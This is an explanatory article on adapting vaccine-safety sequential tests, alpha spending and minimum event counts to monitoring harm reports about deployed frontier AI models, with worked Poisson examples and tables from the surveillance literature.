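# Monitoring harm reports about deployed frontier AI models with the sequential tests and minimum event counts of vaccine surveillance

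## Why repeated checks of harm counts produce false alarms

Post-market surveillance means monitoring a product for harm after the public has begun to use it. Vaccine safety teams often do this sequentially. They compare the running count of adverse events with the count expected from ordinary illness, and repeat the comparison every week or month until the count triggers an alarm or the planned period ends. Some teams add a minimum event count, which forbids an alarm until a fixed number of events has occurred. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, for example, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people month by month and required at least two cases for an alarm.

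Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, have a task that looks similar to vaccine surveillance. After releasing a model to a very large number of people, they receive complaints and have to decide whether there are too many.

### Counting harm against a baseline

Suppose a developer releases a new model and checks the number of harm reports about it every Monday. The previous model drew three reports per million conversations, and the new one handles a million conversations a week. Three per million is the *baseline rate*, the rate of events expected if the new product adds no risk. Multiplying the baseline rate by the use so far gives the *expected events*, written μ, which is 3 after one week, 6 after two, and 12 after four. Sequential tests measure time in μ instead of weeks. If use of the model doubles, μ grows twice as fast, so a rise in reports that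 only matches the rise in use is not treated as evidence of added risk.

Harm counts vary by chance even when nothing is wrong. If events occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k events is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!, where μ is the average count. If reports average three a week (μ = 3), about 5% of weeks will have none and about 3.4% will have seven or more.

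The *relative risk* (RR) is the true event rate divided by the baseline rate. At RR = 1 the model adds no risk, and at RR = 2 events occur at twice the baseline rate. In *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, Kulldorff and Silva (2015) model the event count for a vaccine as Poisson, with mean μ if the vaccine is harmless and RR × μ if it is not.

If the developer checks only once, at the end of the first week, and raises an alarm at any count that a model with no added risk would reach less than 5% of the time, the threshold is seven reports. Six would be too low, since such a model reaches it 8.4% of the time. The *false alarm probability*, or alpha, is the chance of at least one alarm during the whole surveillance when there is no added risk. With this single check, it is 3.4%. *Power* is the chance of an alarm before surveillance ends when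 there is added risk. If the new model doubles the rate of harm, power is only 39%.

Waiting longer before checking makes a real increase in harm easier to detect. A single check after four weeks, with a threshold of 19 reports against 12 expected, catches a doubling about 87% of the time. But by then users have had four weeks of doubled harm, and if the model were very dangerous, that would have been obvious much sooner. So the developer wants to start checking early and check repeatedly.

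Another measure is the *time to alarm*, the average wait, in expected events, among runs that end in an alarm. It should be read alongside power because it leaves out the runs that miss the problem. In Kulldorff and Silva's exact calculations for RR = 1.5, a test that stops after one expected event misses the problem 89% of the time, but when it does raise an alarm, it takes only 0.30 expected events on average.

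### What fifty looks do to a 5% test

Suppose the developer keeps the threshold of seven and judges each week's count separately. Each week has a 3.4% chance of a false alarm. Because the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9665^52, or 83%.

Testing the running total each week reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The 5% thresholds for the total are 7 reports after one week, 11 after two and 15 after three. The probability that a harmless model has set off an alarm is 3.4% by the end of the first week, 6.1% by the end of the second and 7.8% by the end of the third. The overall risk of a false alarm therefore passes 5% within two weeks, even though the risk at each check is no more than 5%. The risk keeps growing for as long as the checks continue, but by smaller amounts, because successive totals share most of their data and a total below its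 threshold one week will probably be below the next week's threshold too.

Clinical trial statisticians worked out decades ago how much repeated checks increase false alarms. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the chance that two equally good treatments will at some point show a "significant" difference if investigators repeat a 5% test as data accumulate.

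| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

Checking weekly for a year means about fifty looks, which raises a test's false alarm rate from a nominal one in twenty to nearly one in three. The last row follows because a running total fluctuates and will eventually cross any threshold set at a fixed number of standard deviations from its expected value.

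The table assumes normally distributed data, evenly spaced looks and a two-sided test. A harm monitor counts discrete events and tests only for an excess, so its figures will differ somewhat, although Pocock reports broadly similar results for other kinds of data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a trial on pupils and finds an error rate of 37.6% after 100 looks, almost exactly the 1978 figure. It also warns that naive repeated testing has no fixed error rate, because the inflation depends on the number and spacing of looks.

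The general remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. By Pocock's calculations, an investigator who plans five looks keeps the overall error at 5% by testing at the 1.58% level each time, and one who plans ten looks tests at about the 1.06% level. The investigator must fix the number of looks in advance. Vaccine teams may want to test after every new case, so they mostly use the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) instead, which sets one threshold for the entire surveillance period.

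When events are rare, a developer who checks a live dashboard could also get an alarm from a single report. If three reports a week are expected, the expected count stays below 0.05 for nearly three hours after launch, so one report in that window is "significant" at the 5% level. Correcting for multiple looks makes such an alarm less likely but doesn't rule it out. Kulldorff and Silva point out that a continuous sequential test can still raise an alarm on the first event if that event comes early enough. They consider this acceptable in some early-stage clinical trials but inappropriate for a product already on the market. Requiring a minimum event count prevents it. It is less clear whether the requirement is useful beyond that, because it also prevents an early alarm about a product that really is dangerous.

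### Why delay matters more after release

Every sequential test involves a tradeoff among power, time to alarm, and how long surveillance runs when it raises no alarm. The best one to sacrifice depends on the setting.

Clinical trials can take years to recruit enough patients. When Pocock and co-workers surveyed a sample of registered cancer trials in the 1970s, the median trial was recruiting 33 patients a year and needed more than four years to reach its target. A design that finishes with fewer patients is therefore very valuable, while discovering harm slightly late affects only the people enrolled.

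After release, the order of priorities reverses, and Kulldorff and Silva rank power first, time to alarm second, and the length of uneventful surveillance last. A few more months of monitoring costs little once the data feeds exist, but each week of delay in raising an alarm also exposes people outside the monitored group, who are most of the product's users.

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) gives two episodes as reasons for building faster monitoring. More than 500,000 American infants had received at least one dose of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, before its manufacturer withdrew it. Studies found that it raised the risk of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, more than twentyfold between 3 and 14 days after vaccination. The painkiller Vioxx left the US market in 2004, and some researchers have argued that its risk to the heart was visible in the data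 up to four years earlier.

Exact calculations also show that running the test longer makes it more likely to detect a real increase in risk. With no minimum event count, a MaxSPRT that runs until 20 expected events has a 45% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5. Extending it to 50 expected events raises the chance to 80%, and extending it to 100 raises it to 98%. The developer with three expected reports a week would reach those limits in about 7, 17 and 33 weeks.

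The ranking applies fairly well to AI models, since a harmful model also reaches all its users at once. The assumption that a test can take a long time applies less well. A vaccine's formula usually stays the same for years, but a developer may change or replace a model within months, possibly before a test that needs 33 weeks to find a modest increase has found it.

The acceptable probability of a false alarm also depends on how people respond to alarms. At the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an alarm leads to follow-up analyses and does not by itself establish that a vaccine caused harm, so a false alarm takes up investigators' time and perhaps reduces public confidence. A developer who treated every alarm as grounds for withdrawing a model would need a false alarm probability much lower than 5%, and would have to accept lower statistical power or slower detection.

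### Active surveillance and voluntary reports

The tests were developed around an unusually good source of data, the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), a network linking the CDC with large US health care organisations. The network began in 1990 and had 13 sites by September 2022, 11 of which supplied data, according to CDC's *Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* page. Investigators choose which adverse events to track before monitoring starts, then each week compare their rate after vaccination with the rate in a comparison group. Davis describes small weekly extracts of five to ten variables, chiefly how many people received the vaccine that week and how many vaccinated people had each outcome, broken down by age and sex. The network monitored 23 serious outcomes in this way for the COVID-19 vaccines. *Incidence of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the Vaccine Safety Datalink*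 reports that records were accessible for about 10.2 million people aged 12 and over. Weekly testing is also the most common schedule in the published literature, used in 10 of the 18 studies that *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed in depth.

This surveillance is *active* because nobody has to decide to report anything. A vaccinated child who has a seizure and goes to an emergency department appears in the records whether or not a parent or doctor suspects the vaccine. The investigators know how many people received the vaccine, so they can calculate μ.

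The United States also runs a voluntary system, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which takes reports from patients, caregivers and others. Davis lists its weaknesses: many adverse events go unreported, some reports contain unconfirmed diagnoses or events that only coincided with vaccination, and the system has neither a count of the people exposed nor an unbiased comparison group. Voluntary reports don't provide a rate of adverse events, but they are still useful for spotting possible problems, and VAERS reports gave the first sign of one with RotaShield.

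Harm reports about AI models resemble VAERS much more than the VSD. A developer has the advantage of knowing from its logs how many conversations took place, but it doesn't know the *reporting rate*, the share of incidents that anyone reports. Suppose users report one incident in a hundred, and then a news story prompts them to report two in a hundred. Reports double while the model behaves as before, and a test that counts reports can't distinguish this from RR = 2. Incentives can also raise the reporting rate. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes the US health department's October 2026 announcement of payments to doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects. If the payments work, reports will rise without any change in the vaccines.

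Monitors must also choose whether to count incidents or reports. An *incident* is one occurrence of harm, or of conduct that could cause harm, however many people report it. A *report* is one submission, complaint or article about an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection edited by hand, makes a similar distinction by giving each incident its own record, to which several source documents may be attached. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the collection at over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. By May 2026 the number of reports had reached 6,173, according to the title of a talk by the database's founder, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Diagnosed cases in the VSD are mostly independent of one another, which is roughly what the Poisson distribution requires, but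 four articles about the same incident are not. If monitors counted reports, a single widely covered incident could therefore meet a minimum count of four, which would otherwise require four separate incidents.

The Poisson version of the MaxSPRT takes its baseline rate from an earlier reference period and assumes that investigators know that rate without error (Silva and Maro, 2026, *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*). Even vaccine data can violate this assumption. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) ran monthly tests on health records from the 2009–2010 H1N1 influenza vaccination campaign. They tested outcomes that experts believed the vaccine could not cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm was false. With a baseline from the previous year, 5% tests that were not corrected for repeated looks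 raised false alarms for 28.0% of the outcomes. The MaxSPRT, which makes that correction, lowered the figure to 18.3%. Most of the remaining excess above 5% came from a baseline that did not fit the people under observation.

A minimum event count raises two questions. The first is whether waiting for a few events improves the test or only slows it down when events are independent and the baseline is right. The second is whether the rule still offers any protection against false alarms when, as with AI models, the baseline is uncertain, publicity changes the reporting rate, and one incident generates many reports.

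## How the vaccine tests set their alarm threshold

A minimum event count is added to a test that already has an alarm threshold, so its effect depends on how that threshold is set. The MaxSPRT, the usual test in vaccine surveillance, adapts a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s.

### Wald's test and the risk it must name in advance

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two specific hypotheses: that the product adds no risk, and that it multiplies the baseline rate by a particular number r. At each look, the investigator divides the probability of the observed count if the relative risk is r by its probability if the relative risk is 1. The result is the *likelihood ratio*. A value of 20 means that the data are 20 times as probable with the raised risk as without it. For Poisson counts, its logarithm is

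LLR = (1 − r)μ + c ln r

where c is the observed count and μ the expected count. Each event therefore pushes the LLR up by ln r, and each expected event pulls it down by r − 1.

As *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains, the investigator recalculates the LLR as data come in and compares it with an upper and a lower limit. The test raises an alarm if the LLR reaches the upper limit and ends with a finding of no added risk if it reaches the lower one. For a 5% false alarm probability and 90% power, Wald's approximations put the limits at ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. Davis recalls that the VSD's developers initially chose this test because it seemed more sensitive than the alternatives and because industry already used it to monitor processes continuously.

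Suppose the developer from the previous section, who expects three reports a week, receives nine in the first week. With r = 2, the LLR is −3 + 9 × 0.693 = 3.24, which triggers an alarm. If the developer had instead set r = 10 to detect a much larger increase, the same nine reports would give −27 + 9 × 2.303 = −6.3. This is far below the lower limit, so the test would classify the model as harmless even though reports were arriving at three times the baseline rate.

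Per expected event, the LLR changes on average by RR × ln r − (r − 1), where RR is the true relative risk. With r = 10, it drifts upward only if the true relative risk is above 3.9, so the test tends to give a false all-clear for smaller increases in risk. With r = 2, the threshold is 1.44. A very small r avoids the false all-clear but makes the test slow to recognise a large risk: with r = 1.2, the nine reports yield an LLR of only 1.04. Kulldorff and Silva call the SPRT very sensitive to the choice of r, and a safety team has no good way to choose it because the team does not know before launch how dangerous an unknown problem will be.

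### Letting the data choose the relative risk

The MaxSPRT removes the choice. At every look it uses whichever relative risk above 1 fits the data best. The derivation is short. The likelihood ratio for a given RR is

[e^(−RR·μ) (RR·μ)^c / c!] ÷ [e^(−μ) μ^c / c!] = e^((1 − RR)μ) × RR^c

because c! and μ^c cancel. Its logarithm is (1 − RR)μ + c ln RR, the same expression as in Wald's test. The slope of this expression with respect to RR is −μ + c/RR, which is zero when RR = c/μ. So the best-fitting relative risk is simply the observed count divided by the expected count, and putting it back into the formula gives the test statistic:

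LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

The statistic is zero when the observed count is at or below the expected count, because no relative risk above 1 then fits the data better than a relative risk of 1.

For nine reports against three expected, the best-fitting relative risk is 3, and the LLR is (3 − 9) + 9 × ln 3 = −6 + 9.89 = 3.89. The data are therefore e^3.89, or about 49, times as probable at triple the baseline rate as at the baseline rate. Eight reports would give an LLR of 2.85, or a likelihood ratio of about 17. If the developer plans to stop after ten expected events, the threshold is 3.47, so an alarm in the first week takes at least nine reports, compared with seven for the single 5% test in the previous section.

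The same ratio also gives a higher LLR when it rests on more reports. Six reports against three expected give an LLR of 1.16, and twelve against six give 2.32. If reports kept coming at exactly twice the expected rate, the alarm would come at the eighteenth report, when nine were expected.

The MaxSPRT has no lower limit, so a first month with few adverse events can't end the test and clear the vaccine. Monitoring continues until the test raises an alarm or surveillance reaches its planned length, T.

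Choosing the relative risk after seeing the data requires a higher threshold. If r is fixed in advance and the product is harmless, Wald's likelihood ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The MaxSPRT uses the r that gives the highest ratio at each look, so a threshold of 20 would produce too many false alarms. The threshold has to be about 32 with T = 10 and about 52 with T = 100. The natural logarithms of these thresholds are the *critical values*, 3.47 and 3.95.

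### Computing the critical value event by event

For a fixed count c, the LLR falls as μ grows, so it can cross the threshold only when an event arrives. The threshold therefore sets a cutoff in μ for each event. The first event raises an alarm if it arrives before μ reaches a certain value, the second if it arrives before μ reaches a higher value, and so on.

Kulldorff and Silva use these deadlines to calculate the critical value exactly, without simulation:

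1. Pick a trial threshold. Their procedure starts with the range from 0 to 50 and tries the midpoint.
2. For each n, find the deadline for the nth event, which is the largest μ at which n events still push the LLR to the trial threshold.
3. Assume that the product adds no risk, and calculate the chance that the alarm comes at the first event, at the second event, and so on up to the end of surveillance.
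4. Add these chances. If the total is above 5%, raise the threshold. If it is below 5%, lower it. Halve the range each time and repeat until the total is 5%.

With T = 10 and a threshold of 3.468, the deadline for the first event is μ = 0.0116. A harmless product has a 1 − e^(−0.0116), or 1.15%, chance of producing an event that early. The alarm comes at the second event if the first comes after its deadline and the second comes by μ = 0.139, which has a probability of 0.74%. Repeating the calculation for later events gives the following figures.

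| Event | Deadline for an alarm (μ) | Chance of a false alarm by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 2nd | 0.14 | 1.9% |
| 3rd | 0.40 | 2.4% |
| 4th | 0.74 | 2.8% |
| 5th | 1.16 | 3.1% |
| 6th | 1.62 | 3.4% |
| 8th | 2.66 | 3.8% |
| 20th | 10 | 5.0% |

For the developer expecting three reports a week, the first report triggers an alarm only if it arrives within 39 minutes of launch. Under an uncorrected 5% test, the limit would be nearly three hours.

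Exact calculation matters because most methods from clinical trials assume that the data are roughly normally distributed, and that approximation is poor when a few events may trigger an alarm. Investigators can look up thresholds in tables published by Kulldorff and Silva, or use free software for cases the tables don't cover.

The critical value rises with T because a longer test has more opportunities to cross the threshold by chance. The increase is slow, from 2.85 at T = 1 to 3.47 at T = 10, 3.63 at T = 20, 3.95 at T = 100 and 4.32 at T = 1,000. For the developer, moving from T = 10 to T = 100 greatly increases power but raises the number of reports needed for an alarm only from nine to ten in the first week, and from 14 to 15 by the end of the second. The investigators have to choose T before they start. If the developer reaches ten expected events without an alarm and continues with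 the threshold of 3.47, the overall false alarm probability rises above 5%.

### Alpha spending

The calculation so far assumes that someone watches the count continuously, but data often arrive in batches, and not always on schedule. Investigators can handle this with *alpha spending*, a plan for how much of the allowed false alarm probability they may have used by each point in the surveillance.

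The idea came out of the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients and is described in *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994). The trial's safety board planned seven meetings and had thresholds for seven evenly spaced looks at the data. At the sixth look, the test statistic was 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23, and after considerable discussion the board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the board had met when members' calendars allowed, not after equal numbers of deaths. The board might also have called an extra meeting, which the thresholds didn't allow for.

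Lan and DeMets (1983) responded to this criticism in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*. In their method, investigators choose a *spending function* α(t) before monitoring starts, where t is the fraction of the planned information collected so far. The function rises from 0 at the start to the full 5% at the end. At each look, the investigators set the threshold so that the chance of a first false alarm at that look equals the increase in α(t) since the previous look. They need to know the times of the current and earlier looks, but not the number or timing of future ones. For a harm monitor, the natural choice for t is μ/T.

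Suppose the developer plans to monitor for two weeks, tests at the end of each week, and divides the 5% false alarm limit evenly between the two tests. Three reports are expected in the first week. A harmless model gets at least seven 3.4% of the time and at least eight 1.2% of the time. The first test is allowed 2.5%, so its threshold is eight. This leaves 3.8 percentage points for the second test, when the expected total is six. A harmless model has a 3.5% chance of having fewer than eight reports after one week and at least 11 after two. The second threshold can therefore be 11, and the overall false alarm probability is 4.7%. The uncorrected weekly tests in the previous section had thresholds of seven and 11 and a false alarm probability of 6.1%, so the correction only raises the first week's threshold by one report.

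If the developer had not carried over the unspent allowance, the second look would have had only 2.5% to spend, and the threshold would have been 12. Silva and Maro carry unspent alpha forward in the same way in a two-look example. *Sequential and SequentialDesign*, a set of workshop slides by Maro, Fireman and colleagues, lists the elimination of "alpha wasting", and of the loss of power it caused, among the improvements to the early vaccine methods. The slides were made for users of Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug safety system.

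Investigators could raise the false alarm probability, deliberately or not, by looking more often when the count gets close to the threshold. DeMets and Lan report that this does little harm with the usual smooth spending functions, even if investigators more than double the frequency of looks after seeing a strong trend. Someone who deliberately abuses an unsuitable function, though, can double the false alarm probability. A developer who checks the dashboard more often after a bad week probably won't raise the false alarm probability much, provided that the spending function stays the same.

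### Early and late spending

Plans with the same total can spend it at different rates. A *convex* plan spends slowly at first and then speeds up, which makes early alarms hard to trigger, while a *concave* plan spends quickly at first and then slows down. The table compares several common plans with a 5% budget. The power plans follow α(t) = 0.05 × t^ρ, where ρ (rho) controls the shape.

| Spending plan | Spent after a tenth of surveillance | Spent halfway |
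|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming type (convex) | under 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Power plan, ρ = 2 (convex) | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| Linear, ρ = 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Pocock type (concave) | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Power plan, ρ = 0.5 (concave) | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Flat MaxSPRT threshold, T = 10 | 2.9% | 4.3% |

Trial designers often prefer the O'Brien–Fleming type of plan. Lan and DeMets calculate that, with five evenly spaced looks at the data, this plan requires a result 4.23 standard errors from zero at the first look but only 1.74 at the last. A one-off test would require about 1.64, so the plan needs few extra patients. DeMets and Lan explain that the board of the heart trial was happy to make early stopping difficult because early patients may not resemble later ones, there are few events early on, and randomisation may not have balanced the groups yet. The board also cared about long-term effects, which an early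 stop leaves unmeasured.

Safety surveillance reverses those priorities. According to Silva and Maro, analysts usually fix the overall false alarm probability and the power, then choose the plan with the shortest expected time to alarm. This favours spending more alpha early, because lower thresholds at the start catch a dangerous product sooner. Less alpha remains for later, so the test needs a larger T to keep its power, but that only prolongs surveillance of products that have raised no alarm. Maro and colleagues therefore assume a concave spending function when they search for the plan with the shortest time to alarm. A Sentinel pilot on ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs known to cause dangerous swelling, used ρ = 0.5.

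A trial with late spending can still stop early for serious harm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial used a plan similar to the O'Brien–Fleming type, though less cautious at the start, and its board stopped it with fewer than 10% of the expected events recorded because the drugs proved harmful. Concave spending mainly helps with less obvious problems. It also relies on the earliest data, and the trial statisticians' doubts about early patients apply to new AI models too, since people who try a model in its first week may differ a lot from later users.

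The last row of the table shows the spending function that the MaxSPRT's flat threshold implies, although nobody chose it. Lan and DeMets note that choosing a threshold is essentially equivalent to choosing a spending function. With T = 10, the flat threshold uses more than half of its false-alarm budget in the first tenth of surveillance. Almost a quarter of the budget goes to alarms raised by a single event, which a minimum event count of two or more would prevent.

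### Continuous testing and testing in batches

A test is *continuous* if any event can trigger an alarm as it arrives, and *group sequential* if the investigators look at the data only at intervals. More looks require more correction, but *Continuous versus group sequential analysis for post-market drug and vaccine safety surveillance* (Silva and Kulldorff, 2015) proves that for any group sequential design, there is a continuous design that is uniformly better.

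Suppose the developer replaces its two-look plan, with thresholds of eight and 11, with continuous monitoring. It now raises an alarm in the first week as soon as the eighth report arrives, and in the second as soon as the total reaches 11. A running count of events never goes down, so a count that reaches eight on Wednesday will still be at least eight at the end of the week. The continuous version therefore raises an alarm in exactly the same cases as the original plan, with the same false alarm probability and power, but does so earlier.

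Maro and colleagues give figures for a larger test that compares two groups. All four designs have a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a doubled risk. Both columns show the total number of events across the two groups.

| Design | Maximum length (events) | Average time to alarm (events) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 112 | 44.2 |
| Four looks | 92 | 50.4 |
| Two looks | 84 | 57.5 |
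| One look at the end | 78 | 78 |

Continuous testing finds the problem after 43% fewer events than a single analysis, but it takes up to 44% more events to finish when there is no alarm. Adding looks reduces power if the surveillance length, T, stays the same. The advantage appears when the investigators extend surveillance to make up for the lost power, or when they keep the group thresholds and act on them sooner.

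Silva and Kulldorff conclude that a surveillance system should get data as often as it can, and that investigators should test whenever new data arrive instead of waiting for more. Many AI developers could receive complaints within minutes, so they are better placed than vaccine teams to follow this advice. A developer that gets only a weekly summary should calculate thresholds for weekly tests. The threshold for continuous testing would be needlessly high, because it allows for alarms between the weekly tests, when none can occur.

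### What the calculations assume

The guarantee of a 5% false alarm probability is exact, but it holds only under these conditions:

- **The baseline rate is known.** The software manual by Silva and Kulldorff (2026), *Exact Sequential Analysis for Poisson and Binomial Data*, cites simulations in which uncertainty about the baseline was negligible if the historical data contained at least five times as many events as T. With less history, it recommends the conditional MaxSPRT, which allows for chance variation in the baseline. For the developer, T = 20 would require 100 past reports, or about 33 weeks of the previous model at the same level of use. T = 100 would require 500 reports and more than three years. Neither a long history nor the conditional test helps if the old baseline doesn't fit the new users.

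- **Events are independent.** The calculation of each deadline assumes that one event makes another no more likely. Two reports of a single incident break this assumption, and the second can easily beat its deadline.

- **Reporting is stable.** An event must have the same chance of entering the data during surveillance as it had during the baseline period. In early trials of the VSD's methods, Davis found that an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what studies before licensing had suggested. The raw data showed strong trends over time in recorded seizures, most likely because data collection had improved.

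- **Nobody revises the data.** Silva and Maro call this the "anchoring" assumption: each look keeps all the earlier data unchanged and only adds to them. Suppose the developer raises an alarm at eight reports in the first week and then finds that one was a duplicate. A harmless model reaches the corrected count of seven 3.4% of the time, which is more than the 2.5% that the plan allowed, so the test would not have raised an alarm on the correct data.

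## What a minimum event count does when the assumptions hold

A minimum event count (M) prevents alarms before M events have occurred. Properly applied, it doesn't change the overall false alarm probability, because investigators recalculate the critical value to keep that probability at 5%. Since the first few events can no longer cause false alarms, investigators can set a lower threshold for later events without exceeding 5%. Kulldorff and Silva calculated exactly how this change affects power and time to alarm, assuming that events are independent and the baseline is right.

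### Giving up early alarms for a lower threshold

Suppose the developer also tracks a rare harm in which the model reveals one user's private data to another. The developer counts each confirmed leak once and expects one a month if the new model is no worse than the old one. The developer plans to stop surveillance at 20 expected leaks (T = 20), which takes 20 months at steady use.

With no minimum (M = 1), the critical value is 3.628, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 38. If the developer requires at least four leaks (M = 4), the critical value drops to 3.176 and the ratio to about 24. The table gives the resulting deadlines in expected events and in calendar time, assuming 30-day months.

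| Event | Deadline with M = 1 | Deadline with M = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 (7 hours) | no alarm possible |
| 2nd | 0.13 (4 days) | no alarm possible |
| 3rd | 0.37 (11 days) | no alarm possible |
| 4th | 0.71 (21 days) | 0.82 (24 days) |
| 6th | 1.57 (47 days) | 1.74 (52 days) |
| 10th | 3.71 (111 days) | 3.99 (120 days) |

With M = 1, but not with M = 4, a single leak four hours after launch raises an alarm, even if no other leak follows for months. If leaks instead occur on days 5, 14, 19 and 23, the test with M = 4 raises an alarm on day 23, while the test with M = 1 raises none because each leak comes too late to trigger one. Even at the end of surveillance, 33 leaks are enough for an alarm with M = 4, while M = 1 requires 34.

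Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on which models would have triggered the early alarms it gives up. The power calculation uses the same deadlines but assumes events arrive RR times as fast. With M = 1, the chance of an alarm on the first event is therefore 1 − e^(−RR × 0.0099), which is 1.0% for a harmless model, 2.0% for one that doubles the risk and 9.4% for one that multiplies it by ten. The chances of an alarm on any of the first three events are 2.1%, 6.9% and 75%, respectively.

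Ruling out alarms on the first three leaks frees about two-fifths of the 5% budget. If the model doubles the risk, only about 7% of runs lose an early alarm, and some of those still raise one later. If the model multiplies the risk by ten, three-quarters of runs have to wait for a fourth leak. The lower threshold helps much less in that case, because a fourth leak usually arrives well before either deadline.

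### Improvised minimums

Before exact thresholds were available, some vaccine teams required two or three events and left the threshold unchanged. Kulldorff and Silva call the result conservative, meaning the real false alarm probability is below the stated 5%. If the developer required four leaks but kept the threshold of 3.628, the false alarm probability would be about 3.4%.

The improvised rule reduces false alarms, but it also reduces power and never makes an alarm come sooner, because it can only cancel or postpone alarms. Any run that raises an alarm under the rule would have raised one at the same moment or earlier without it.

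A team that wants a 3.4% false alarm probability can set alpha to 3.4% and compute the critical value for M = 4, which gives this same test. The mistake is believing that the test runs at 5% and planning its power accordingly. Maro and colleagues list the properly calculated minimum among the methodological improvements to vaccine surveillance and say its purpose is to prevent early signalling, but the recalculated threshold also makes later alarms easier.

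### Power and speed over twenty expected events

For T = 20, Kulldorff and Silva give the following results. The days assume the developer's baseline of one leak a month.

| M | Critical value | Power at RR = 2 | Time to alarm at RR = 2 | Time to alarm at RR = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.628 | 92.1% | 6.96 (209 days) | 0.28 (8 days) |
| 3 | 3.288 | 93.6% | 6.62 (199 days) | 0.33 (10 days) |
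| 6 | 2.998 | 94.8% | 6.57 (197 days) | 0.60 (18 days) |
| 10 | 2.717 | 95.7% | 6.96 (209 days) | 1.00 (30 days) |

If the model doubles the rate of leaks, requiring a minimum of six events reduces the developer's chance of missing the problem from 7.9% to 5.2%. When an alarm does occur, it comes 12 days sooner on average than with no minimum. A minimum of ten raises power a little more but eliminates the gain in speed.

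For any fixed T, power rises with M because the test has fewer opportunities to raise a false alarm and can therefore use a lower threshold. The lower threshold makes some alarms earlier, but the minimum delays others until enough events have occurred. At RR = 2, the first effect is larger for minimums up to about six events, and the two cancel out by a minimum of ten.

At RR = 10, a minimum event count delays alarms more than the lower threshold speeds them up. Leaks then arrive about every three days, so the average wait is 0.6 expected events for the sixth leak and 1.0 for the tenth. These match the times in the table because almost every alarm comes on the first event that the rule allows, so the lower threshold can't make it any earlier. Compared with no minimum, a minimum of six delays the alarm by nearly ten days, during which the model leaks the data of about three more users. A minimum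 of ten delays it by three weeks, during which there are about seven more leaks.

The same figures give an estimate of how high a minimum can be before it delays alarms. If an alarm is practically certain, the average number of events at the alarm equals the relative risk multiplied by the average time to alarm. With no minimum and T = 20, that is about 8 events at RR = 3, 5.6 at RR = 4 and 2.8 at RR = 10. A minimum well below these numbers seldom delays the alarm, but one well above them determines when it comes, whatever the threshold.

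How much the delay matters also depends on the baseline rate. Raising M from 1 to 6 adds 0.32 expected events to the delay at RR = 10. That is 18 hours for complaints expected three times a week, ten days for leaks expected once a month, and nearly four months for a harm expected once a year. Kulldorff and Silva recommend the same range of minimums for rare and common events. This is consistent when delay is measured in expected events, but a developer worried mainly about a very rare harm waits months longer for a signal. A harm grave enough to justify action after one incident needs a separate rule.

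### Comparing minimums at equal power

Comparing average time to alarm at a fixed T can make a high minimum look slower than it is. At RR = 1.5 and T = 20, raising M from 1 to 10 increases power from 45% to 56% and the average time to alarm from 8.68 to 9.47 expected events. This average covers only runs that end in an alarm. The test with M = 10 raises an alarm in some runs where the test with M = 1 does not, and if these alarms tend to come late, they pull the average up.

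Kulldorff and Silva therefore hold power constant and let T vary, giving each value of M whatever surveillance length it needs to reach that power. For tests designed to have 95% power at RR = 1.5, the fastest choice of M depends on the true relative risk:

| True relative risk | Minimum with the shortest time to alarm |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |

Designing the tests around a relative risk of 2 instead gives similar results. The pattern follows from how many events an alarm normally takes. A slight increase in risk takes dozens of events to establish, so ruling out alarms on the first nine sacrifices almost nothing, and the lower threshold helps throughout. A fourfold increase shows up within about six events, so a minimum has to be small to avoid delaying the alarm.

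The size of the gain is easiest to see in very long surveillance. With T = 200, every version of the test detects a relative risk of 1.5 or more virtually every time, so the average times can be compared directly. Kulldorff and Silva give these, in expected events:

| True relative risk | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 6 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33.00 | 31.47 | 30.47 | 29.88 |
| 2 | 9.62 | 9.25 | 9.11 | 9.33 |
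| 3 | 3.01 | 2.93 | 3.07 | 3.71 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 2.54 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

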